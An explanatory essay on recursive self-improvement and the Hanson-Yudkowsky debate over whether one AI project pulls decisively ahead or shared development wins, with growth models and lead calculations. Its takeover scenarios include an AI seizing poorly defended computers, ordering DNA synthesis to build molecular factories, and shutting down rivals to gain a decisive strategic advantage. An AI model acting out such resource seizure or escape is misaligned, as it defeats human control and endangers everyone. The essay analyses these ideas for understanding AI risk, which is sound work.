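# Recursive Self-Improvement by a Single Agent versus Shared AI Development

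## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI's gains in ability help produce further gains in that AI or its successors. The idea dates from the 1960s, before anyone could build such machines. By 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that make them, and an old disagreement about the process had begun to matter in practice. One side expects whoever starts the process first to pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. The other expects developers who trade, copy or pool their advances to improve faster than any developer working alone.

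Suppose one AI project is three months ahead of another. The leader stops selling its systems, publishes nothing, and uses each gain to make its AI better at AI research. The other project sells access to its AI, buys tools from specialist firms, swaps methods with partners, and reads whatever its competitors publish. The lead grows if each improvement makes the next one come much sooner, but it shrinks if the second project's partners find more than the leader can find alone, or if the leader's discoveries get out. Well-informed people disagree about which project would be ahead two years later, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

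### Good's argument

The argument behind this discussion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything again.

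Good left the repetition implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with a machine that people designed and that is better than people at design. It can design something more intelligent than any machine people can design. Because people designed this machine too, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

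Chalmers then sets out the argument as three premises. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after, within decades. The third is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a loss of interest, or somebody stopping the work. Chalmers also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across systems, and grants that a critic might deny this.

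The argument depends mostly on its last premise. A series of ever better machines may improve only a little in total. If the first successor improves by ten points, the next by five, and each later one by half as much as the one before, every machine is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. Good's reasoning supports a series of improving machines, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes.

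The premises also leave open how many machines there are and who owns them. Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected intelligent machines to communicate in order to act together, and remarked that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Good thought that if the first two appeared in America and Russia, they would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. Good also wanted there eventually to be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. So Good, whom people usually credit with the idea of the runaway machine, had already imagined rivals pooling their abilities and thought this would happen without much trouble.

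### Takeoff, singleton, decisive strategic advantage

Writers differ in how broadly they use "recursive self-improvement." Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it very broadly. In his sense, the term applies whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. In the narrow sense, a program improves itself with no human help. The broad sense is more useful here because someone using the narrow one could say that recursive self-improvement isn't happening yet and miss most of what the dispute is about.

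A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff is local if one agent or project leaves all others behind, rather than many advancing together.

Two more terms describe where a local takeoff might end. A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's phrase, is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. A singleton is a single agent or authority that makes all the most important decisions in the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that it can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

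A project could take off alone, gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a singleton, but such an advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. An agent might also hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it. A singleton can form without any one party winning, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a moral code that spreads until everyone follows and enforces it. Developers who shared everything could also come under a singleton by agreement.

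### Speed and locality are separate questions

How fast AI improves and how unevenly the gains are distributed are separate questions, but discussions often combine them, as do the best-known numbers in the field. Those numbers come from a 2008 exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10 percent. Because that event is both sudden and local, the two figures don't cover a sudden change that many developers go through together, or a slow one inside a single project.

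Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could produce a takeoff that is both fast and shared, cutting the doubling time of the world economy to months while spreading the growth over many competing firms and machines. Falling AI prices are already a small-scale example of quick, shared improvement, since every customer gets the lower price. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites estimates that the price of getting an AI to reach a fixed score on a standard test has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023.

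Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the usual example of a slow change with a local winner. Its share of world output rose eightfold, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The rise took generations, and Britain still got far ahead before other countries caught up, even though they could watch it happen, buy the machines and hire the engineers.

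Although the questions are separate, faster improvement can increase a leader's advantage. If two projects follow the same path of improvement three months apart, and ability on some measure grows tenfold a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.8. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the same three-month gap puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 3.2, and at ten thousandfold a year by a factor of 10, even though the follower has not slowed down. Ord therefore expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

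However, the calculation holds the delay fixed at three months. If a follower can copy, buy or steal what the leader has found, it may cut the delay to one month while growth accelerates, and the gap need not widen. At a hundredfold a year, a one-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.5, less than the three-month lead did at the slower pace. Much of the dispute is about how the delay changes as growth accelerates.

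### What "a single agent" can mean

In the older literature the agent is usually one program. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument, a machine that can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware might go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Here "self-improvement" literally means that the machine modifies itself. Good saw one reason for building such a machine. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

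The agent can also be a laboratory, meaning a company with its staff, computers and models, where the current models help build the next ones. The laboratory ends up with a better model, but the models that helped build it stay much the same, so no single program has to improve itself.

The agent can also be a state. Forethought considers whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economically. If growth gets faster as an economy gets larger, an early lead keeps widening, and the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. A state may contain several laboratories that compete and hire each other's staff. The same takeoff could then be local to one country but shared among its companies, so it matters whether a writer is comparing countries or companies.

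The loops that exist today run through laboratories. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, draws its evidence from company reports. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI systems complete 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. People still choose the direction of that work. A laboratory also doesn't own every part of its loop. Several of the forms Ord lists can stay inside one company: a model can make the training of its successor cheaper or more effective, adjust its own internal settings, or improve its harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Other forms consist of better chip designs and manufacturing methods, which usually pass through suppliers that also sell to the laboratory's rivals.

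### How developers make and improve models

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text and other data, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on particular tasks. They can improve the model with more computing power, better algorithms, or better data, some of which AI systems now generate.

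Genewein and colleagues give rough rates for the first two. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. Algorithmic efficiency, the ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, has grown about threefold a year, or perhaps sixfold. Multiplying the lower figures gives a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective" computing power. On that measure, a three-month lead at today's pace is the factor of 1.8 worked out above. Effective computing power is an input, and Genewein and colleagues say plainly that nobody knows how steeply ability rises with it.

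According to the report, most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes that add up, and only a few came from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. This matters for sharing because a large community can look for small changes in parallel, while a lone project has to find each one itself or find a way to search much faster.

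Searching for improvements takes experiments, because researchers can rarely tell by thought alone whether a new idea will help. They train small models with and without it, compare the results, and try the promising ideas again at larger scale. These experiments run on the same scarce chips as the main training runs and the models that serve paying customers, so an AI that produces ideas a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for chips to test them.

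### The two positions

In the classic version of the single-agent view, one project builds one AI, which goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes this as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original picture, and Yudkowsky restated the expectation of a local takeoff in a 2013 technical report. A more modest version replaces the single AI with a laboratory and requires only that the laboratory's lead widen with each round of improvement. This version fits the AI of 2026 better and is harder to dismiss.

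Kokotajlo reports hearing several times the opposing argument that the classic picture is unrealistic because technology seldom jumps. On this view, AI will grow continuously across many projects, with advances passing between them through trade and theft, and a project that cuts itself off will fall behind those that don't. When projects share advances, partners and customers may also be able to use them long before outsiders can.

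The dispute over the two projects three months apart is partly about speed. The leader's AI may think far faster than any person, but it has to wait for chips and training runs, and people disagree about how much calendar time the faster thinking saves. They also disagree about whether the trading project gains more from its partners' discoveries than it loses by sharing some of its own. The leader's secrecy may fail, because staff change employers, spies copy files, and anyone who can use an AI can learn something from its answers. The laboratories of 2026 provide some evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, but the largest of them sell their models widely while keeping their training methods private, so they resemble neither project very closely. Even if the leader stays ahead and has the best AI in the world, it is unclear whether that would let it overrule a rival with an army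 or a government that can cut off its electricity.

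## The case that the first agent to improve itself pulls ahead

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for a local takeoff in a series of blog posts during his 2008 exchange with Hanson, and returned to it five years later. He argues that the agent, a single program, would improve much faster than one would expect from economic history, and without much outside help.

### Better tools and better minds

Hanson opened the exchange with a post, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, about an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements for its own toolmakers, and it plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas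 Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s to help them build still better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson wanted to know why an AI's cycle of self-improvement should keep accelerating when Engelbart's had not.

Yudkowsky answered in a 2008 post, *Recursion, Magic*, that Engelbart's loop did not improve the engineer's brain. A computer might make people 10 percent better at various tasks, including some involved in designing computers, but people who are no cleverer than before still do most of the work. Hanson thought 10 percent was absurdly low for an office worker. Yudkowsky replied that the only gain that matters here is in making tools that help make still better tools. He asked readers to imagine instead that every mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

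An AI could improve the algorithms it uses to think. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, which is an ordinary programming task except that the AI itself thinks with such an algorithm. If it finds a better one, it can install it and do all its later work, including work on itself, with a better memory. Farming, writing and the scientific method each made further inventions easier, but the brains doing the inventing stayed nearly the same. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected level" and expected AI to remove the protection.

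Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* compares recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest collects the same amount each year, so the total after time t is y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. An owner who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate. At 10 percent, $100 earns $300 in interest over thirty years if the owner spends it and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it. Human technology already compounds this way while human brains stay the same, so Yudkowsky expected growth steeper than ordinary compounding once the brains improved too. For example, he thought Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would be unlikely to keep its old pace if the improving computers were doing the research.

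### When improvements set off more improvements

A program can improve itself and still gain little. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code that runs faster, and it can do this to its own code. *Recursion, Magic* supposes that a compiler makes itself 20 percent faster. It can then look for a few more shortcuts in the same running time, which brings the total gain to 24 percent. Another round brings it to 24.8 percent, and the total levels off at 25 percent. The compiler works faster, but it never gets better at finding new kinds of shortcut.

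EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer. It used rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for a space war game called Traveller. It also had rules for inventing and revising rules, including themselves. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and later developed one to investigate cases close to extremes. EURISKO became champion at Traveller without having played a human before. Its progress then stalled, even though Lenat was helping it weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because EURISKO could change almost anything about itself but understood too little to pick good changes.

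The reproduction number is how much further gain each gain in AI research ability produces, relative to how fast research gets harder. Gains compound if it is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. For the compiler, the number is 0.2, since each speed-up leads to another one-fifth as large. Yudkowsky calls the reproduction number k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of further fissions that each splitting atom causes.

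His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. With k at 0.9994, radiation in such a pile rises a little and levels off. Fermi ran the pile at 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between layers 56 and 57. Someone who had only watched the first 56 layers being added without incident would have had no reason to worry about the 57th.

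*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also uses Fermi's pile to explain how fast self-improvement could be. About 0.6 percent of the pile's neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would be in that more dangerous state if it could turn gains into further gains without waiting for something slow, such as a new chip factory. Its generation time, the calendar time from an AI to its better successor, would be short, and people might have no chance to step in.

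Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the nuclear pile as an argument by analogy. Neutrons all do the same thing, but a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. The argument therefore needs evidence about how hard the next improvement is to find.

### What evolution suggests about the returns

The 2013 report describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", ability grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work would produce about 6.91 units of ability, and putting those 6.91 units back in as extra work would add less than 0.01 units of ability. In an "intelligence combustion", k stays slightly above 1, as Yudkowsky thinks it has for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually because no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. He attributes roughly this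 view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the generation time is short.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out comes from human evolution. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It works only through the selection of small changes, yet it kept producing better brains at a steady or rising rate. Yudkowsky reasons that if the returns on improving a brain fell steeply below the human level, there should be some trace of it.

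Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took up the gradualist side, objected that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. When nobody is trying to improve an ability, it can remain far below what is possible and then improve sharply after a small change. AI companies are always trying to make their products more useful, so they should find such gains as soon as they become possible, a few at a time. Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but not that it would therefore be smooth.

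Christiano's point seriously weakens the case for a sudden jump around the human level. It does less to weaken the case that returns stay high, because evolution got from an ape's abilities to a human's without making the brain a hundred times larger.

### Flat or explosive

Yudkowsky expects a closed loop of self-improvement either to peter out or to explode, because small differences in returns build up when each round feeds the next. He thinks an AI could keep improving at a pace people can follow only if returns fell by just the right amount at every stage. *Hard Takeoff* calls this very narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole."

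In the comments, a reader called Phil noticed that Yudkowsky had written in the same post that nobody can calculate the path of a takeoff, and asked how he could then know that a slow one was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that calculating exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth.

The problem with this reply is that astronomers know roughly how an asteroid's possible paths are distributed, but nobody knows this about the possible returns on AI research. The bond equation, dy/dt = my, doesn't contain a keyhole either, because m can be any positive number and growth can therefore be arbitrarily slow or fast. The keyhole appears only if m changes as the AI improves, and then the answer depends on how m changes.

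*Hard Takeoff* also describes events that could push an AI past the threshold in one step. An AI on a thousand processors might be improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a lot of computing power. Even if 10,000 times the hardware makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, those changes would take five years, and each later improvement in its code would run on all the new hardware as well. Yudkowsky expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory the way researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

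The hardware jump is probably harder to achieve now than it looked in 2008. Developers already train their leading models on the largest clusters they can get, so there is proportionally less idle hardware for a model to spread onto.

Yudkowsky also wrote down what would count against him. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers with only partial insight would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI added little to its own design. Language models have followed something close to that path. He ruled out such an AI continuing smoothly past very clever humans, still without insight into its own workings and without an explosion. That prediction is harder to assess, because models now take part in AI research and so no longer fit the description of an AI that can't work on AI.

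### Why one program would do it alone

Many AIs could in principle go through a fast takeoff together. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks why the country that knows most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, which Yudkowsky attributes to useful genes being unable to cross from one line to the other. On this account, compounding gains let the leader keep pulling ahead when others can't acquire those gains.

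Yudkowsky had several reasons to think that an AI's gains would stay within the project that made them. The AI projects of 2008 were so different from one another that a change to one program's code was of little use to another. Leading projects might also keep their research secret, as hedge funds do with their trading methods. And a project that found something powerful enough would have no motive to sell it. As an extreme case, Yudkowsky imagined a simple trick that gives whoever finds it superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology five seconds later. A rival is unlikely to find the trick within the same five seconds, and the finder would gain far more by keeping it secret than by selling it, even for a billion dollars. He didn't think this scenario was plausible, but used it to show that high enough returns produce a single winner under almost any other conditions.

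Yudkowsky also doubted that many AIs could substitute for a single large one. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do a human's job. A thousand scientists may together have read every paper in their field, but they have to share what they know in words, while a single mind that had read every paper could notice the connections directly. He understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialized AIs, each matching humans only in its own field. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could match people at biology research, for example, without most of the machinery it would need to learn other jobs. He compared such a program to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

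On these assumptions, a small lead can become a very large one. In the report's most local scenario, the nearest competitor is seven days behind. The leader's abilities rise sharply near the end of its self-improvement, so a seven-day lead gives it a large enough technological advantage to shut the competitor down or limit its growth.

Yudkowsky based his confidence mostly on the size of the returns, and less on the differences between AI designs. By 2013 he had partly conceded the argument about designs. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their algorithms. He wrote that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him towards thinking that a takeoff spread over many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

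### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reduces the question of returns to one line. A system's intelligence increases at a rate equal to the work that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how much work it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. With I for intelligence, W for work and R for recalcitrance:

dI/dt = W / R

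If a team puts in 100 units of work a month, and each further unit of intelligence takes 20 units of work, the system gains 5 units of intelligence a month. At first people do all the work. The system takes over more of it as it improves, and if it keeps improving, its contribution will eventually far exceed the team's. Bostrom then sets work equal to intelligence (W = I), so the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R. How the system's intelligence grows from there depends on R, the work needed for each further unit.

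If recalcitrance is constant, a system that is twice as intelligent does twice as much work and so improves twice as fast. Its intelligence therefore grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = cI for some constant c, intelligence grows only linearly, even if the system does all its own research. A system twice as intelligent does twice as much work in a given time, but each further unit of intelligence also takes twice as much work. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, growth accelerates but remains slower than exponential, with intelligence increasing roughly as the square of the time elapsed.

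Recalcitrance could also fall as the system improves. With R = c/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I²/c, and its solution is

I = c / (T − t)

where T is a date that depends on the starting point. This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at T. No physical system can do that, so the formula must stop applying some time earlier.

Bostrom suggests Moore's Law as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. If a fixed team doubles a system's ability every two years, the second doubling adds twice as much ability as the first for the same amount of work, so each unit of improvement takes half as much work. If such a system took over the research, its growth would be hyperbolic. This would confirm Yudkowsky's hunch that Moore's Law could not stay exponential.

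However, chip makers kept increasing their effort, spending more and more on research and factories. If effort grew as fast as the chips improved, recalcitrance was constant, and a closed loop would give ordinary exponential growth. If effort grew faster than that, recalcitrance was rising, and the loop would give slower than exponential growth. In one of the posts that he and Hanson reprint, Yudkowsky lists rising investment with diminishing returns among the explanations that fit the record of Moore's Law equally well.

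### What becomes of a three-month lead

How far a rival falls behind depends heavily on the kind of growth. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, exactly three months later. The table gives the leader's ability divided by the follower's.

| How the leader's ability grows | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 21 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly, in proportion to t | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
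| Exponentially, doubling every six months | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Hyperbolically, in proportion to 1/(24 − t) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Suppose two agents follow the same growth curve, one three months behind the other. Under linear growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks towards 1, because three months' progress becomes a smaller part of the total. Under exponential growth the ratio stays the same, however short the doubling time. Of the three types of growth, only hyperbolic growth makes the ratio rise, and most of the rise comes at the very end.

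A reproduction number above 1 is not enough for a leader to draw away from a follower on the same path. Either each round of improvement must yield proportionally more than the last, or the rounds must get shorter. Fermi's pile had a reproduction number above 1, but if a second pile had started four minutes after the first and grown at the same rate, it would always have had a quarter as many neutrons.

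The calculation also assumes that nothing leaks from the leader to the follower. In the hyperbolic case, the ratio is 1 plus the follower's delay divided by the months left until month 24. At month 12 the delay is three months and twelve months remain, so the ratio is 1.25. To hold it there, the follower must keep its delay at a quarter of the time remaining, which would be difficult because the delay must shrink to one month by month 20 and about a week by month 23. A follower that needs a full month to copy anything would be behind by a factor of 2 at month 23, even after cutting its delay from three months to one.

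If the leader's growth levels off, the follower catches up. If a leader with a three-month lead hits a ceiling at month 23, the follower reaches the same level at month 26, unless the leader uses those three months to act against the follower.

A lead can matter even if the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely. At this growth rate, a three-month lead is always a factor of about 1.3, so when the leader reaches 200, the follower is at about 152. If something very valuable becomes possible at 200, only the leader can do it for the next three months.

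### Do returns fall too quickly?

The first agent to improve itself keeps pulling ahead only if improvements don't become harder to find too quickly, the agent can make them by itself, and rivals can't copy them.

On the first requirement, Hanson objected that equations like these prove very little because they leave out whatever usually mutes such growth. He compared them to dot-com business plans, in which sales crawl along for a while and then shoot up. A company could examine many models of demand, find that about half show explosive growth, and present itself as a wonderful investment, but very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

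Hanson also denied that AI's feedback loop was as new as Yudkowsky claimed. A larger population has more people to invent things. Cheaper transport lets an economy specialize more, including in transport, which then improves further. Economists know of many loops like these, yet long stretches of accelerating growth are rare. Hanson thought the acceleration in human history was concentrated in three sudden jumps.

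Yudkowsky answered that much of what slows human economies comes from their being made of humans. People have poor incentives, organizations run into trouble as they grow, and governments regulate and tax more when times are good. He didn't think any of this would carry over to a single mind. He pointed out that demand for some companies' products does explode, and asked for a more basic reason why returns must diminish. Hanson replied that anyone looking for improvements takes the easiest ones first.

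Hanson's stronger argument is that the easy improvements are found first, which would be true even of a single mind with no taxes or office politics. Yudkowsky's best response, in *Hard Takeoff*, is to ask why the easy improvements should run out at about the human level. There must be some limit to what a given amount of hardware can do, but if it is far above the human brain, a takeoff could go a long way before reaching it. This is a reasonable point about the limit, but it doesn't show how quickly improvements get harder on the way there, which determines whether a lead widens.

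Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's growth model, in which computers replace workers, treated computers only as a cheaper supply of labour and left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson answered that the simplest models in economics use one number for all labour, which covers both how many workers there are and how fast each one thinks. He accepted that a model could treat research differently.

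If the agent is a laboratory, Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson loses some of its force, because a laboratory has managers, budgets and regulators, and its AI systems work inside the same organization. Either kind of agent still faces the problem that the easiest improvements are used up first, but people can try to measure this effect. Forethought does so in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which compares the feedback from AI doing AI research with diminishing returns in software. The paper uses data on how fast AI software has improved and how much more research effort it took to sustain that improvement. In Bostrom's terms, Forethought is trying to find out whether recalcitrance is rising or falling.

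### Can the leader do the work by itself?

In Yudkowsky's 2013 account of a local takeoff, the AI needs some outside help. It starts with improvements it can make immediately, by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers. By the time these run out, it is smart enough to work out how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which produce much faster processors for it.

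Part of this has since happened in another way. AlphaFold, a specialized program from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, without self-improvement or molecular factories. This doesn't refute the scenario, in which a much more general AI does the work, but it shows that AI can solve a field's famous hard problem while the steps expected to follow remain undone.

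Without a shortcut of this kind, an AI has to get its processors from the chip industry and run experiments. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar and think, when it would have to test its ideas, and some tests need equipment on the scale of a particle accelerator. AI research doesn't need equipment that large, but it does need training runs.

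Christiano replied to the argument from self-improvement that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is great at it. Bostrom's equation shows why this matters. If people supply 95 units of work and the AI supplies 5, doubling the AI's contribution raises the total only from 100 to 105. If the AI supplies 95 units and people supply 5, the same doubling raises the total to 195. If AI passes through all the stages in between, it will come to drive its own improvement gradually, and several projects may be far along in that process before any of them can do without outside help. Yudkowsky could accept most of this and still expect the last stages to pass very quickly, as they do in the hyperbolic row of the table above. The leader would then become self-sufficient late, but others would have little time left to catch up.

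### Can rivals copy?

This requirement has changed the most of the three since 2008, when Yudkowsky could point to a field in which hardly any two projects had the same design. The leading language models of 2026 are mostly variations on the transformer, so an improvement that works in one laboratory has a good chance of working in another, if the other laboratory learns of it.

How easily a rival learns of an improvement may depend on what sort of improvement it is. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* emphasizes insights, by which Yudkowsky means knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He expected that AI programmers who had insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those who didn't. But an insight is also about the easiest kind of advance to lose to a rival, because it can fit into a short paper or the head of an employee who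 changes jobs. A thousand small adjustments to a training process are much harder to take, though rivals can make that kind of progress themselves a piece at a time.

Some people still expect a new kind of AI to restore the old conditions. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a sharp, local takeoff in which a far more powerful type of AI appears suddenly in an unprepared world. This AI would need much less computing power than today's language models, so its inventors would depend less on chip suppliers and large partners. Other laboratories' experience with language models might also help them less in catching up. But a rival that got hold of the method could also run it on little hardware.

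## The case that developers who share outrun one who works alone

A rival that only copies can at best catch up with the leader, but Hanson argued that developers who trade tools and knowledge improve faster than any of them could alone. A project that stopped trading would therefore fall behind even if none of its secrets leaked. His evidence came mostly from the history of other technologies, and he set most of it out in the 2008 posts reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

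### What Engelbart's team lacked

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself until it can dominate most industries. The idea relies on a real process in which one kind of tool helps people improve a second kind, which helps them improve a third, and the chain sometimes leads back to the first. If the loop is short and each tool helps a lot with the next, the whole set improves quickly for a while. Hanson thought such bursts usually ended soon, and the only exceptions he allowed for were the three great jumps in growth that came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

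Engelbart's start was about as good as UberTool's could be. In 1962 he published a detailed plan for using computers to build better computer tools, an idea few others had had, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the results to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team displaced nobody, and its tools don't seem to have made it much faster even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

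In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky put rough numbers on his objection that the loop didn't make people smarter. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 percent. The team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a company makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent better at making it speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that a company that can't realistically hope to outpace the rest of the world might as well join it.

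He thought an AI would be different because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders used to do. But by the same arithmetic, a project that makes 1 percent of the progress it uses and then cuts itself off must become a hundred times as productive just to keep its old pace, and one that makes half must double its output. A company loses far less if it keeps its own advances secret but goes on buying and reading everyone else's, which it can do as long as the others let it.

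Computers had helped people design better computers for decades, and Yudkowsky agreed that no company or country had turned a lead in computing into lasting dominance. Someone who wrote better software still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and could do little to speed up either supplier. He thought a project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world only if it brought most of its supply chain in-house.

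### What makes the best competitor pull away

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and asked how much better the best one would be than the rest. He listed fifteen factors, of which these six matter most for AI:

| Factor | Effect on the winner's margin |
|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Wider, because some firms can spend more than others |
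| Cumulative advantage | Wider, if winning one round helps a firm win the next |
| Lumpy design | Wider, if quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| Interdependence | Narrower, because the winner's suppliers share its gains |
| Information leaks | Narrower, because other firms copy the best one |
| Shared standards | Narrower, because firms can more easily use what leaks |

Hanson noted that with more competitors, the best beats the second-best by less but beats the average by more. Suppose each firm's product gets a random score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. With four firms, the best score averages 80 and the second-best 60. With nine firms, they average 90 and 80, so the winner's margin over the runner-up falls from 20 to 10, while its margin over the average firm grows from 30 to 40. This result depends on scores having a ceiling. If a few products can be many times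 better than the rest, as they might be when design is very lumpy, extra competitors need not bring the top two closer.

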